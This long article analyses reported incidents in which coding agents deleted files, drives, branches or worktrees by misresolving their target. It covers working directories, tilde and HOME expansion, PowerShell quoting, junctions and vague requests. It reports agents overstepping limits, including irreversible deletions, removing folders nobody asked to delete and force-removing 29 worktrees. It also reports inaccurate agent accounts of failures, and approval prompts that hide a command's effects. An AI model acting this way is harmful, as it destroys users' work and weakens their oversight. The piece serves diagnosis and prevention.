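This is especially awkward after an interruption, because users often interrupt an agent to correct it and then let it carry on. The conversation would still have contained the earlier move into `Builds/Xcode`, so the model had a reason to treat that as the shell's current directory. If the shell had been there, the delete would have been harmless, or at least as intended. The case is therefore a misresolved target, and an unusually clear one, since the reporter traced the error to a particular fault in the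 harness.

In a more destructive case, issue 34514, Claude Code ran `rm -rf` from the root of a repository instead of from a build subfolder. The command deleted `.git`, the hidden folder where Git stores a project's history, and with it more than 76 commits, or saved versions of the project. The user had not yet pushed these commits to a server, so they may have existed only on that computer. While trying to recover, the agent discarded all the code during a rebase, an operation that reapplies commits on top of a different starting point.

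Deleting `.git` removed the local history, and restoring committed files from that history is the usual remedy when an agent deletes source files. A plain `rm -rf *` ordinarily leaves `.git` alone, so the command probably covered hidden files as well. Claude Code's sandbox was off, but it might not have helped, since Anthropic's documentation says that sandboxed commands can write to the working directory by default, and here that was the repository itself.

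In the third case, issue 13763, a user was setting up a project with Vite, a tool for building websites. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, ran Vite's set-up commands in the wrong directory, and every file in the user's development folder disappeared. Set-up commands are meant to start in an empty folder. If the folder contains files, Vite's set-up program offers to remove them, which may be how the loss happened, though the summary by Zhong and colleagues doesn't say so. The command doesn't look like a delete, so a reviewer looking for `rm` could easily have approved it.

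All of these commands took their target from the working directory instead of naming it, which made the damage much worse. `rm -rf *` will delete something in almost any directory. If the agent in issue 17410 had instead run `rm -rf Builds/Xcode` from the project root, it would have deleted the right folder. Running that command from inside `Builds/Xcode` would most likely have deleted nothing, because nothing there would have matched the name.

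### The Gemini CLI case, July 2025

An agent can also lose files without running a delete command. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, lost a user's files while trying to move them. The AI Incident Database (2025) dates the incident to 21 July 2025. The user, Anuraag Gupta, was a product lead at the security company Cyware. He isn't a developer and called himself a "curious product manager experimenting with vibe coding", according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*.

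Gupta asked Gemini to rename a directory and move its contents into a new subdirectory. According to a news report kept by the AI Incident Database, Gemini correctly pointed out that it couldn't rename the directory it was in, and suggested creating a new directory and moving the files there. It ran `mkdir` to create the directory. The command failed, but Gemini began to move the files as though the directory existed.

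The moves then overwrote every file but one, according to the AI Incident Database's summary, and attempts to undo them failed. Users quoted Gemini's final message in a discussion on frontpage, a site that mirrors Hacker News. Gemini wrote that the project directory was now empty, that its `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that it had lost Gupta's data.

To see how a move can destroy a file, suppose an agent wants to move ten files, `idea1.txt` to `idea10.txt`, into `..\archive`, a folder that doesn't exist. According to tldr's *move*, a short guide to the Windows command, `move` puts a file in the target if the target is an existing directory, and renames the file if it isn't. So `move idea1.txt ..\archive` succeeds, but it turns `idea1.txt` into a file called `archive`, one level up.

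The agent then runs `move idea2.txt ..\archive`. A file named `archive` now exists, and if `move` replaces it, the contents of `idea1.txt` are lost. Each later move overwrites the previous file in the same way. Every command succeeds, but after ten moves the original folder is empty and nine files are lost. Only `archive` remains, with the contents of `idea10.txt`.

Microsoft's documentation suggests that this sequence is less automatic than most accounts of the incident imply. By default, `move` asks for confirmation before it overwrites a file. It skips the prompt if the command includes `/y`, if the `COPYCMD` environment variable presets that option, or if the command runs inside a batch script. Without one of these exceptions, the second move should have asked for confirmation. The documentation doesn't cover missing target folders or commands sent by another program, such as a harness.

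The result also depends on the shell. The AI Incident Database's notes refer to Gupta's record as a PowerShell conversation, and in PowerShell, a newer Windows shell, `move` is another name for the command `Move-Item`. According to Microsoft, when someone moves several files to a folder that does not exist, `Move-Item` gives the first file the folder's name, then reports an error because a file with that name already exists. In the example, one file would be renamed and the other nine would stay where they were, so no files would be lost and the original folder would not be empty.

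The files could therefore have overwritten one another, but only under particular conditions. In the simplest case, Gemini moved them with separate commands and no confirmation prompt appeared. Gemini's message refers to "move commands" in the plural, but it describes the files as having gone to "an unknown location", not as having overwritten one another. Gemini had no good way to find out which was true because, by its own account, it couldn't search outside the project directory. Its explanation of the `mkdir` failure is also a guess, as the word "likely" indicates.

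On Linux the same ten commands would destroy nine files without any special setting, since the equivalent command, `mv`, normally overwrites files without a confirmation prompt. A slash at the end of the target, as in `mv idea1.txt ../archive/`, would prevent this, because the command then fails unless `../archive` is an existing directory.

Whatever happened to the files, listing the new directory before moving anything into it would have revealed the problem in time. Gemini could also have joined `mkdir` and the first move with `&&`, so that the move ran only if `mkdir` succeeded. This would have required a shell that supports `&&` and a `mkdir` that reported its failure through its exit status.

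### The agent's memory of the directory

The agents in these cases seem to have relied on the conversation to tell which directory they were in. A `cd Builds/Xcode` or `mkdir` in the conversation shows only that the agent sent the command, not that it worked or that the shell is still in the same directory after an interruption. A person relying on a written log would have the same difficulty, but a terminal prompt normally shows them the current directory after each command.

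An agent can get the same reading by running `pwd`, but if it runs `pwd` in one call and the delete in the next, the harness may reset the directory in between. In issue 17410, a `pwd` before the interruption would have given the right folder but been out of date by the time of the delete. The agent has to check the directory in the same call as the delete and make the delete depend on the result. If the call prints the directory and deletes the files regardless, the output only shows the mistake after the files are gone.

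The Cursor reports show that careless models don't explain all of these errors. An agent that read the last line of its output would have seen the directory it had asked for and had no reason to doubt it. In the frontpage discussion of Gupta's case, the commenter gpm reported seeing coding tools that didn't detect whether a terminal command had failed, and others that cut off so much of the output that it was useless. A model can't check the previous step if the harness doesn't show it the result. The output of `pwd` is better evidence than the harness's label because it comes from the shell that is about to run the command.

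Some losses leave too little evidence to tell which part failed. In *Possible stale Cursor sandbox state after CLI exit*, a 2026 report, a user's repository vanished after a temporary folder disappeared and later attempts to create new ones failed. The user suspected that a clean-up step had taken its target from an outdated setting, such as the working directory or the variable for the temporary folder's path. Cursor's staff replied that its sandbox couldn't have issued the deletion. The suspicion is reasonable, because a clean-up command with an empty or outdated path can delete the wrong directory, much as a delete after a failed `cd` can, but nobody has shown that this is what happened.

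### Changes to Claude Code and Cursor

Anthropic has added a setting to Claude Code, `CLAUDE_BASH_MAINTAIN_PROJECT_WORKING_DIR`, which returns the shell to the project's directory after each command. nikiforovall.blog recommends it to users whose agent loses track of its current directory. The setting stops a forgotten `cd` from affecting later commands. But if an agent runs `cd` in one call and `rm -rf *` in the next, the deletion will always run in the project root, so the agent has to put both in the same call. The setting would not have saved the files in issue 17410, which were lost because the shell unexpectedly returned to the root.

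Cursor's staff told reiz_fizz that they had found the cause of the ignored directory field and were working on a fix. In the meantime, they recommended using absolute paths or starting each command with `cd`, an absolute path and `&&`. This is sound advice for other harnesses too, since such commands don't depend on the harness keeping track of the current directory.

But putting `cd` in front of a command can conflict with the filters that decide which commands need approval. Many filters compare the beginning of a command with a list, so `cd app && npm test` doesn't match an entry for `npm test`. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, Claude Code's VS Code extension put a `cd` in front of every command, so commands that the user had already approved stopped matching. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Code no longer asks for approval when a command starts with `cd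 <project-dir> &&`, which makes the safer form less tiresome to use.

Zhong and colleagues list a report of a worse version of this conflict in Codex, whose approval prompt displayed only the part of a command before the first `&&`. For `cd /home/ana/shop/web/build && rm -rf *`, a user would have seen only the `cd` command, but approving it would also have allowed `rm -rf *` to run.

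## How can a path lead a delete outside the folder it was meant for?

An absolute path protects against a wrong working directory only if the system looks up the path the agent intended. The shell may rewrite part of the command before the delete runs, and a second shell may then interpret the result differently. Even a correct path can lead outside the intended folder if one of the folders in it is a link to another folder.

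### The tilde

The shell replaces an unquoted tilde with the path of the home directory before it starts the command, so the command never receives the tilde. This step is called *tilde expansion*. The harmless command `echo`, which prints whatever it receives, shows the effect:

| Command | Output on Ana's computer |
|---|---|
| `echo ~` | `/home/ana` |
| `echo ~/shop` | `/home/ana/shop` |
| `echo "~"` | `~` |
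| `echo ./~` | `./~` |

A tilde is also a valid folder name, and an agent can create such a folder by accident. If it runs `mkdir -p "~/backup"`, the quotation marks stop the shell from expanding the tilde to the home directory, so `mkdir` creates a folder called `~` in the working directory. Someone who then tries to remove that folder with `rm -rf ~` deletes the home directory instead. The command that deletes the stray folder is `rm -rf ./~`.

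In Claude Code issue 12637, from 28 November 2025, Claude Code had created a directory named `~` by mistake and later tried to delete it with an unquoted `rm -rf ~`, according to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*. The tilde case in the survey by Zhong and colleagues may be the same incident. Docker sells sandboxes for agents and has a reason to make such stories alarming, but anyone can confirm with `echo ~` that the shell expands an unquoted tilde to the home directory.

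Ten days later, a Reddit user called LovesWorkin reported that Claude Code had wiped a Mac while cleaning up packages in an old repository. The user gave the log to Claude, which picked out the command, as Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the next day:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three arguments are ordinary project folders, and the fourth is the home directory. The slash after the tilde makes no real difference, although Docker blames it for the loss. In Campfyre's copy of the post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, Claude warned that the command would also remove the keychain, where a Mac stores passwords, and Claude Code's credentials.

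Nobody has established why the agent added `~/`. Docker suggests that the model may have copied a pattern from its training data or treated the home directory as part of the cleanup. Or the repository may have contained a stray folder named `~`. Some directory listings put a slash after each folder's name and would show this one as `~/`, alongside `tests/`, `patches/` and `plan/`. In that case, the agent made the same mistake as in issue 12637.

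Docker also includes issue 10077, which the developer Mike Wolak filed on 21 October 2025. Claude Code had run `rm -rf` from the root directory on his Ubuntu system. The log contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders, and all the files he owned were gone. He had not switched off permission prompts. Docker says the permission system failed to detect how the command would expand, but according to Zhong and colleagues the logs didn't capture the exact command, so we can't be confident that this was a tilde error.

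### The home directory as a variable

The shell replaces an unquoted tilde with the path in the environment variable `HOME`. Programmers sometimes set this variable to a temporary folder so they can test a program without changing their own settings.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files in Codex. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), said this most often happened when the model tried to redefine `HOME` as a temporary directory and mistakenly deleted the real home directory. The users had given Codex full access, without a sandbox or automatic review.

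Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the commands, but the shell's rules make this mistake easy. For example:

`HOME=/tmp/demo echo "$HOME"`

On Ana's computer, `HOME=/tmp/demo echo $HOME` prints `/home/ana` rather than `/tmp/demo`, because the shell fills in `$HOME` before it applies the new value. With `rm -rf` in place of `echo`, the line would delete her home directory. The new value applies only to that one command, so a clean-up command on the next line would also use the real home directory. Double quotation marks prevent tilde expansion, but they don't stop the shell from filling in a variable.

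### Quotation marks on Windows

The Windows command `rmdir /s /q "D:\shop\old build"` deletes a folder and its contents without asking for confirmation. The path needs quotation marks because it contains a space. The command belongs to `cmd`, the older Windows shell, but an agent working in PowerShell can run it with `cmd /c`. If the agent puts the whole command in quotation marks, it has to *escape* the marks around the path, which means labelling them as ordinary text.

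Many programming languages use a backslash for this, but PowerShell uses a backtick. Suppose an agent tries to print a greeting in PowerShell:

`Write-Output "say \"hello\""`

An agent that writes `"say \"hello\""` in PowerShell expects the text `say "hello"`. PowerShell treats the backslash as an ordinary character and ends the text at the next quotation mark, so the first piece is `say \`. If the same thing happens to `"rmdir /s /q \"D:\shop\old build\""`, the first piece is `rmdir /s /q \`. On Windows, a backslash by itself means the top of the current drive, so the command would target that instead of the `old build` folder.

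In February 2026, a user asked Codex for a PowerShell script to remove the cache folders that Python creates. The script instead deleted the contents of the user's F: drive, including project files and Docker data, according to Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026). RobotDyn's *A Single Backslash in ChatGPT Script Led to Catastrophic Data Loss* says the path was reduced to a single backslash. Notebookcheck also attributes the deletion to a misplaced backslash. These articles all retell one Reddit post, so their agreement adds little evidence, but the explanation fits PowerShell's rules.

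A Cursor user called Aleksey_Nm provided much better evidence in *[Windows] Agent Shell* (2026). On 28 July, a subagent, a helper to which the main agent delegates work, had finished converting an Excel file and wanted to delete one temporary folder. It was running on the model Grok 4.5. Cursor's record of the session contains the command:

`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\""`

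The drive's change journal recorded about 210,000 deletions in roughly 40 seconds. Aleksey_Nm blames the last backslash and the fact that the shell was working inside the folder it was deleting. The first backslash may matter more. The error messages listed paths with no drive letter, such as `\Program Files\cursor`, as you would expect if `rmdir` had received only `\`. The working directory was on D:, so `rmdir` emptied that drive.

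The command returned an error and the temporary folder still existed, so the subagent concluded only that the clean-up had failed, even though the error messages listed folders far outside the target. Cursor's staff confirmed that this kind of quoting can make a delete resolve to the top of the drive. They said they were tracking the pattern but had no date for a fix.

*Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* describes a similar loss in Cursor. The user asked the agent to move a project folder to another drive, which it did. The agent then tried to delete the empty original folder, which the user hadn't asked it to do, and nested quotation marks in the command made it delete C:\ instead. About 200 GB was lost.

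### The Antigravity deletion

The best-known case involves Google's Antigravity. The AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026) dates it to 27 November 2025. The user, identified only as Tassos M, was a Greek photographer and graphic designer who knew a little web programming. He was building a program that would let him rate photos and then sort them into folders, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025).

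The program's cache had to be cleared before its server could restart. Windows Central reports that when Tassos asked Antigravity to clear it, the agent deleted the contents of his D: drive. He had turned on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. He couldn't recover the files, but he had already backed up most of them on another drive.

When Tassos asked whether he had given permission to delete everything, the agent said he hadn't and that its command had "incorrectly targeted the root" of the drive. Fudzilla reports that the agent later said the system had mishandled the command. A How-To Geek article in the AI Incident Database attributes the loss to a path-parsing error and suggests that the intended target was a project folder such as `.vite`. Zhong and colleagues list the case as a fault in handling quotation marks.

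That explanation is plausible, especially since Cursor's staff later confirmed the same fault in their own product. But the AI Incident Database gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. If the agent wrote exactly that, the model wrote the wrong path and no shell misinterpreted it. If the recorded command was only the effect of a longer one with bad quoting, the agent may have named the right folder. The agent's account comes from its own reading of the logs, and it gets at least one detail wrong. It said `/q` had bypassed the Recycle Bin, but `/q` only skips the confirmation, and `rmdir` never uses the Recycle Bin.

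A Google spokesperson told The Register that the company took such issues seriously, knew of the report and was investigating. Tassos accepted part of the blame for trusting the tool, but said Google was also to blame for building a system with no guardrails against obviously dangerous commands. In July 2026, another Antigravity user reported losing a C: drive in *CRITICAL BUG*, and also blamed the way the software parsed a path.

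A larger group of reports appeared in March 2026, soon after OpenAI released a Codex app for Windows. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user reported losing more than 370 GB and another about 700 GB. Several users had asked for a small task, such as removing unneeded files from a project. Most of those who mentioned their settings had given Codex full access, though one used the default permissions.

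The first user blamed the app rather than the model, because Codex had never done this to him inside Cursor. The Cursor reports weaken that argument, since they describe similar losses there with other models. OpenAI's staff escalated the thread and later said the team was working to improve Codex on Windows, but didn't give a cause. At least two users had also lost their chat history, which makes the original commands harder to find. Either bad quoting or a wrong working directory would explain much of what these users describe.

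### Square brackets in PowerShell

Web frameworks such as Next.js use folder names like `[id]` for pages whose address contains a variable part. In PowerShell, square brackets are a *wildcard*, a pattern that can match several names, and `[id]` matches a single letter, either `i` or `d`. The command `Get-ChildItem [id]` therefore lists items called `i` or `d`, not the folder called `[id]`. A delete with the same pattern would remove the wrong items if they existed. The `-LiteralPath` option makes PowerShell treat the brackets as part of the name.

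Treating brackets as wildcards usually makes a delete match too little, so it can hardly explain the loss of a whole project. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe reported that Claude had tried to remove an `[id]` folder and deleted the entire `webapp` directory that contained it. According to Claude, the command used `rd` (the same as `rmdir`) in `cmd`, which doesn't treat brackets as wildcards. The agent may have switched to `cmd` after PowerShell failed to find the folder, which would have exposed it to the quoting problem, but that is a guess.

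A Cursor user lost an F: drive after running PowerShell's `Remove-Item` on a nested project folder. Path expansion, the cause named in the report's title (*Possible catastrophic deletion triggered by Remove-Item path expansion in Cursor*), is the user's suspicion, not a finding.

### Links and junctions

A *symbolic link* is an entry on the disk that points to another file or folder. Suppose Ana's `web/build` folder contains `images`, a link to the folder where she keeps her original photos. `ls web/build/images/` lists the photos as if they were inside `build`. `rm -rf web/build` removes the link but not the photos, because `rm` doesn't follow links it finds inside a folder. But `rm -rf web/build/images/*` deletes the photos, because the shell replaces the asterisk with each photo's name and `rm` receives those names as ordinary files to delete.

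Windows has both symbolic links and *junctions*, an older type of link that points from one folder to another on the same computer. By default, creating a symbolic link requires special permission but creating a junction doesn't, so development tools often use junctions. To a user browsing the disk, a junction looks much like an ordinary folder.

A program that deletes a folder typically lists the contents, deletes the files, and does the same in each subfolder. When it finds a link, it should remove the link without entering it. In Python, the usual check for a symbolic link, `os.path.islink`, returns false for a junction. Python didn't have a separate check for junctions, `os.path.isjunction`, until version 3.12. A script that uses only `os.path.islink` treats a junction as a normal folder and deletes the files inside it.

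### The 48,218 files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had made this mistake. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he was using it to repair software that analysed historical stock-options data. He had told it to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the working files alone.

Ten of the eleven repairs went smoothly. For the last one, the agent had to replace an old test environment, which the developer called a "mirror", with a fresh copy. The old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which pointed back to the live files. The agent wrote its own Python script to delete the mirror. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the script was meant not to follow symbolic links, but it didn't recognise junctions and followed them into the live project.

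The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Only the 7,332 files in the mirror were supposed to be deleted, and the other 48,218 were live.

The deletion also destroyed most of the project's local Git history. The script removed `.git/objects`, which stores the contents of committed files, and `.git/refs`, which records where each branch points, along with the logs of earlier branch positions. Git's index, a list of the files it tracks, survived with 7,221 paths, so Git could still identify the missing files but could no longer restore them. The developer apparently had no copy of the repository on a remote server.

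The agent noticed the damage and reported it at once: "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." By the test used for the earlier cases, it misresolved its target rather than knowingly disregarding the order to leave the live files alone. It treated everything it deleted as part of the mirror, and the request would have covered the deletion if that had been true. It had anticipated the danger of links but guarded against only one type.

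All of this comes from one Reddit post, which has since disappeared. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* says that Claude Code "allegedly" deleted the files. The other reports draw on the same post, so they don't confirm it independently. The figures add up, and the failure matches how Python treats junctions, but nobody has published the script and logs in a form outsiders could check.

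Claude Code issue 36339 is an earlier report of the same kind. According to cc-safe-setup, a site that distributes safety add-ons for Claude Code, a junction made a project subfolder point to the user's home directory, and the agent followed it and deleted the whole directory. Professional programmers also overlook junctions. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44470* (2026) records a security flaw that Anthropic fixed in Claude Desktop for Windows, in which one of the app's services created files in a folder without checking whether the folder was a junction.

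### Model errors, harness defects and approval prompts

The fault doesn't lie in the same place in all these cases, and neither does the clue that might have revealed it.

| What went wrong | Source of the error | What the command shows a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Unquoted `~` for a folder of that name | Model | A delete of the home directory |
| Extra `~/` in a list of folders | Model | The home directory after three project folders |
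| `$HOME` after an attempt to redefine it | Model | A variable whose value depends on the shell's rules and earlier steps |
| Backslashes around quotation marks in PowerShell | Model and harness | The full path of the right folder |
| Square brackets in PowerShell | Model | The name of the right folder |
| Junctions inside a test copy | Model, in a script it wrote | A script that deletes the test copy |

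Zhong and colleagues class both the tilde and the quoting errors as the model's incorrect use of a tool. This seems right for the tilde, since the shell followed an old, well-documented rule. The quoting errors are harder to blame on the model alone. Models from OpenAI and xAI produced similar commands in different products, so the problem isn't specific to one model. The harness gives the model a shell on Windows and passes along its commands without checking what a delete will target. It could instead offer a delete tool that takes the path as a separate argument, so that no shell has to interpret quotation marks. Unlike the case where Cursor ignored the directory field, none of the well-explained cases here was caused by a harness defect alone. The cause of the March losses in the Codex app is still unknown.

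A user could have caught the stray `~/` by reading the command before it ran. The Cursor command would have been much harder to catch, because an approval prompt would have shown the full path of the right folder. To see the danger, the user would have to know that PowerShell would interpret the line and that it doesn't escape quotation marks with a backslash.

In the junction case, the command probably showed very little of what it would do. If an agent runs a script, the approval prompt may display only the script's name. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. A filter that blocks `rm` would also miss a script that deletes files through Python's `os.remove`.

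The script named the right folder and included a precaution against links, so even a user who read all of it would not have learned that there was a junction on the disk. Running `dir` in `cmd` would have shown this, because it prints `<JUNCTION>` instead of `<DIR>` beside each folder that is really a junction.

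## How do agents come to delete, reset or push to the wrong branch?

The Git repository on Ana's computer has *local* branches, and the copy on her team's server, nicknamed `origin`, has *remote* ones. A local and a remote branch can share a name without containing the same commits, and deleting one doesn't delete the other. `git push` sends commits from a local branch to the server. Git can record a remote branch as the *upstream* of a local one, and under some settings the upstream determines where a push goes. Edits that Ana hasn't committed aren't part of any branch. They exist only in the folder where she made them, so a command can destroy them and leave every branch intact.

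An agent can pick the wrong branch because a word like "old" covers more branches than the user meant. It can also be wrong about the state of the repository when it runs a command whose target depends on that state.

### "Clean up old branches"

In the case from Anthropic's incident log, the agent used a pattern to choose which remote branches to delete, though the user may have meant only local ones. Anthropic hasn't published the pattern. Even if the user did mean remote branches, the word "old" didn't specify which ones. Anthropic says its automatic reviewer would now block the deletion, partly because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

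Suppose Ana's repository, which she shares with her colleague Ben, has twelve branches besides `main`. A branch counts as merged if `main` contains all its commits. An open *pull request* is a pending proposal to merge a branch, which colleagues can review.

| Branch | Author | Merged | Days since last commit | Open pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fix-typo` | Ana | Yes | 200 | No |
| `new-logo` | Ana | Yes | 95 | No |
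| `cart-total` | Ana | Yes | 12 | No |
| `search` | Ana | No | 3 | No |
| `gift-cards` | Ana | No | 40 | Yes |
| `dark-mode` | Ana | No | 120 | No |
| `checkout-test` | Ana | No | 20 | No |
| `login-v1` | Ben | Yes | 150 | No |
| `photo-zoom` | Ben | Yes | 2 | No |
| `tax-rules` | Ben | No | 100 | Yes |
| `api-cache` | Ben | No | 5 | No |
| `release-1.0` | Ben | No | 300 | No |

Ana is currently working on `search`. She asks her agent to clean up the old branches, and the agent could reasonably interpret "old" in any of these ways:

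| Reading of "old" | Branches deleted | Of these, not merged | Of these, Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged into `main` | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| No commits for 90 days | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| No open pull request | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Not Ana's current work | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Only `fix-typo`, `new-logo` and `login-v1` are old under all four readings, but every branch is old under at least one. An agent that followed the third reading would even delete `search`, because Ana hasn't opened a pull request for it yet.

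Under the first two readings, an agent would delete almost the same number of branches, but only three of them are the same. `photo-zoom` is finished, although Ben last changed it two days ago. `release-1.0` has had no commits for 300 days, perhaps because that version works and some customers still use it. An agent can't tell from the date of the last commit whether anyone still needs a branch.

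After choosing a measure, the agent still needs a cut-off. In this repository, it would delete seven branches with a cut-off of 30 days, six with 90 days, and two with 180 days. The agent also has to decide whose branches to include. If it considers only Ana's, it would delete three branches under either the first or the second reading, but the first includes `cart-total` and the second includes `dark-mode`. Git records an author for each commit but no owner for a branch, so the agent can only infer who owns a branch.

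By default, Git also checks less before deleting a remote branch than a local one. `git branch -d` deletes a local branch only if all its commits are in its upstream, or in the current branch if it has no upstream. `git branch -D` skips this check. `git push origin --delete`, which deletes a remote branch, never checks this, although the server may have its own rules. An agent that mistakenly deletes remote branches instead of local ones also removes copies that other people use.

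A branch's name doesn't reliably show any of the properties in the first table. If the pattern in Anthropic's case matched names, it selected branches by a criterion the user hadn't mentioned.

### "Cancel my job"

In Anthropic's other case, the user meant one particular job, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on the cluster. A search for the closest name always finds something unless the cluster is empty. Suppose Ana's job `resize-ana` finished a minute before she asked the agent to cancel it. An exact search would find nothing, so the agent would have to report that or ask her. A similarity search might find `resize-anna`, which belongs to someone else.

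The word "my" specified the owner, and similar names are weak evidence of ownership. If the cluster records who submitted each job, the agent could have excluded other people's jobs before comparing names. Anthropic doesn't say whether the agent had this information, whose job it chose or whether the deletion went through.

### The 29 worktrees at Mergify

Alexandre Gaubert works on the dashboard of the software company Mergify and uses Claude Code every day. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (2026), he describes how a request to remove one worktree led his agent to delete all the others.

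Claude Code can create a separate worktree for each task. Over a few weeks, Gaubert had accumulated about 30, each on its own branch, and several contained uncommitted work. The folder for one of them, `gifted-babbage`, no longer existed, but Git still listed `main` as checked out there, so he couldn't switch to `main` anywhere else. He asked Claude Code to remove the stale worktree, and the agent did so with `git worktree remove --force`.

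The agent then pointed out that he had about 30 worktrees and offered to "clean up and remove the ones you don't need anymore". Gaubert replied, "Yeah go ahead." He expected the agent to work out which ones were stale and perhaps show him a list. Instead, it wrote a loop that went through every folder in `.claude/worktrees` and ran this command on each:

`git worktree remove --force ".claude/worktrees/$name"`

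Thirty seconds after his original request, all 29 active worktrees were gone, including partly finished features that he had never committed.

The loop had no condition to separate the worktrees Gaubert needed from the ones he didn't, and it used `--force`. Either mistake alone would have done much less damage. According to Git's manual, `git worktree remove` only removes a clean worktree unless given `--force`. A clean worktree has no changes to tracked files and no untracked files (files that Git isn't keeping versions of). Without the flag, the loop would have removed the clean worktrees, which Gaubert could have recreated from their branches, and returned an error for the ones with unfinished work.

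Gaubert thinks the agent copied `--force` from the first removal, of `gifted-babbage`, where he says it was necessary because the folder no longer existed. But the manual lists a different command for that situation, `git worktree prune`, which clears Git's records of worktrees whose folders are gone. If the agent had used it, there would have been no `--force` to copy. A *lock*, which protects a worktree from removal, would also have stopped the loop, because removing a locked worktree requires `--force` twice.

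"The ones you don't need anymore" is even harder for an agent to interpret than "old". An agent can estimate age from dates in the repository, but whether Gaubert needed a worktree depended on his plans. Uncommitted work was probably the best evidence of that in the repository, since people tend to need work they haven't finished, but the agent used a flag that made Git disregard it.

### Whether Gaubert authorised the deletion

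One could object that the agent didn't act on the wrong target, because it asked for permission and the user gave it. Gaubert partly agrees. He writes that the agent took his words literally and that he was the one who didn't mean what he said. He also admits that, after weeks without trouble, he had stopped reading the commands Claude Code showed him for approval.

But a literal reading of the conversation doesn't support the deletion. The agent offered to remove the worktrees Gaubert no longer needed, and he said yes. That would cover all 29 only if he needed none of them. The agent had included this restriction in its offer but left it out of the command.

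His habit of approving commands unread is a better argument for the objection. The preview would have shown a loop over the whole folder, the `--force` flag and no filter, so someone who knew Git could have caught the mistake. He implies in his post, but doesn't state, that he approved this command without reading the preview. But the preview wouldn't have listed the 29 names or shown which worktrees contained unfinished work. Zhong and colleagues count 31 reports in which approval prompts gave the user too little information about a command's effects.

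Anthropic's automatic reviewer has made a similar mistake about consent. In most of the wrongly allowed actions that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" but had not mentioned a *force-push*, a push that can overwrite commits on the server. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. By this standard, Gaubert did not authorise removing 29 worktrees with `--force` when he asked to remove one stale worktree and replied casually to a vague offer.

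Gaubert probably could have prevented the loss, but the 29 worktrees still weren't the ones he meant. By the test used for the earlier cases, the agent misresolved its target, because the removals would have been fine if he had needed none of them. How researchers classify such cases also affects how common they appear. Zhong and colleagues exclude reports in which the user explicitly requested the destructive action, so a researcher who applied that rule and accepted the objection would leave out a case like Gaubert's.

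### A new branch that pushes to `main`

Sometimes the mistake comes from a branch setting rather than vague wording. *Autonomous mode and a git push I almost missed*, a blog post, describes a near miss in which commits from a branch called `feature-x` went to `main`.

The blogger runs Claude Code inside isolated containers and creates worktrees for it with a script called `git-wtadd`. The script had started `feature-x` from `origin/main`, the local record of the server's `main` branch, so Git recorded the server's `main` as the upstream of `feature-x`. When the blogger pushed `feature-x` using GitKraken, a graphical Git client, GitKraken pushed to the server's `main` without a warning.

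According to a heading in the post, the push "nearly" went to `main`, but according to the text it ended up there. The blogger made this push, not the agent, but it is still relevant because agents work in worktrees like this one and would inherit the same setting.

The difference between the safe and unsafe starting point is easy to miss:

`git worktree add -b feature-x ../feature-x main`

`git worktree add -b feature-x ../feature-x origin/main`

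If the local `main` is up to date, both commands create a new branch with the same files. But according to Git's documentation, under the default setting of `branch.autoSetupMerge`, Git sets an upstream automatically only when a branch starts from a remote-tracking branch such as `origin/main`. So the second `feature-x` has `origin/main` as its upstream and the first has none. An agent that started work later could not tell this from the files.

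The blogger says that a plain `git push` from the second branch also goes to `main`, with a warning. This is true only under some settings. Another part of Git's documentation describes the setting `push.default`, which determines what happens when a push doesn't name a destination:

| `push.default` | What `git push` does from `feature-x` if its upstream is `main` |
|---|---|
| `simple`, the default since Git 2.0 | Refuses, because the two names differ |
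| `upstream` | Sends the commits to `main` |
| `current` | Sends the commits to a remote branch called `feature-x` |

An agent that runs a plain `git push` on an ordinary installation is therefore safe from this mistake at first, because Git refuses the push. The agent's next step may matter more. Git's error message suggests two commands, one for each possible destination, and the first is `git push origin HEAD:main`. An agent that runs the first command would send its commits to `main` after all.

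The blogger changed `git-wtadd` to remove the upstream whenever its name differs from the new branch's name. The first plain `git push` then fails, and `git push -u origin HEAD` pushes to a remote branch with the same name and sets it as the upstream. For existing worktrees, `git branch -vv` lists each branch with its upstream, which shows whether a branch like `feature-x` is tracking `origin/main` before anyone pushes.

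### A hard reset in a shared directory

The command `git reset --hard origin/main` moves the current branch to the same commit as `origin/main` and makes the tracked files match that commit, discarding any uncommitted changes to them. The command specifies the commit but not the branch or folder to change, which Git determines from the working directory. It is usually harmless in a worktree that an agent has just created, but in a folder where a user has been working for two days, it can destroy everything the user hasn't committed.

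Zhong and colleagues summarise a report of this kind, Claude Code issue 33850. A user was running several instances of Claude Code when one ran the command in the main working directory and destroyed two days of uncommitted work for Pulumi, a tool that sets up cloud infrastructure from code.

The summary doesn't explain why the agent wanted a reset. If it thought it was in its own worktree, or that all the changes in the folder were its own leftovers, it misresolved its target. If it knew the changes were someone else's and discarded them to get a clean start, it took an unrequested action, or ignored an instruction if it had a rule against this.

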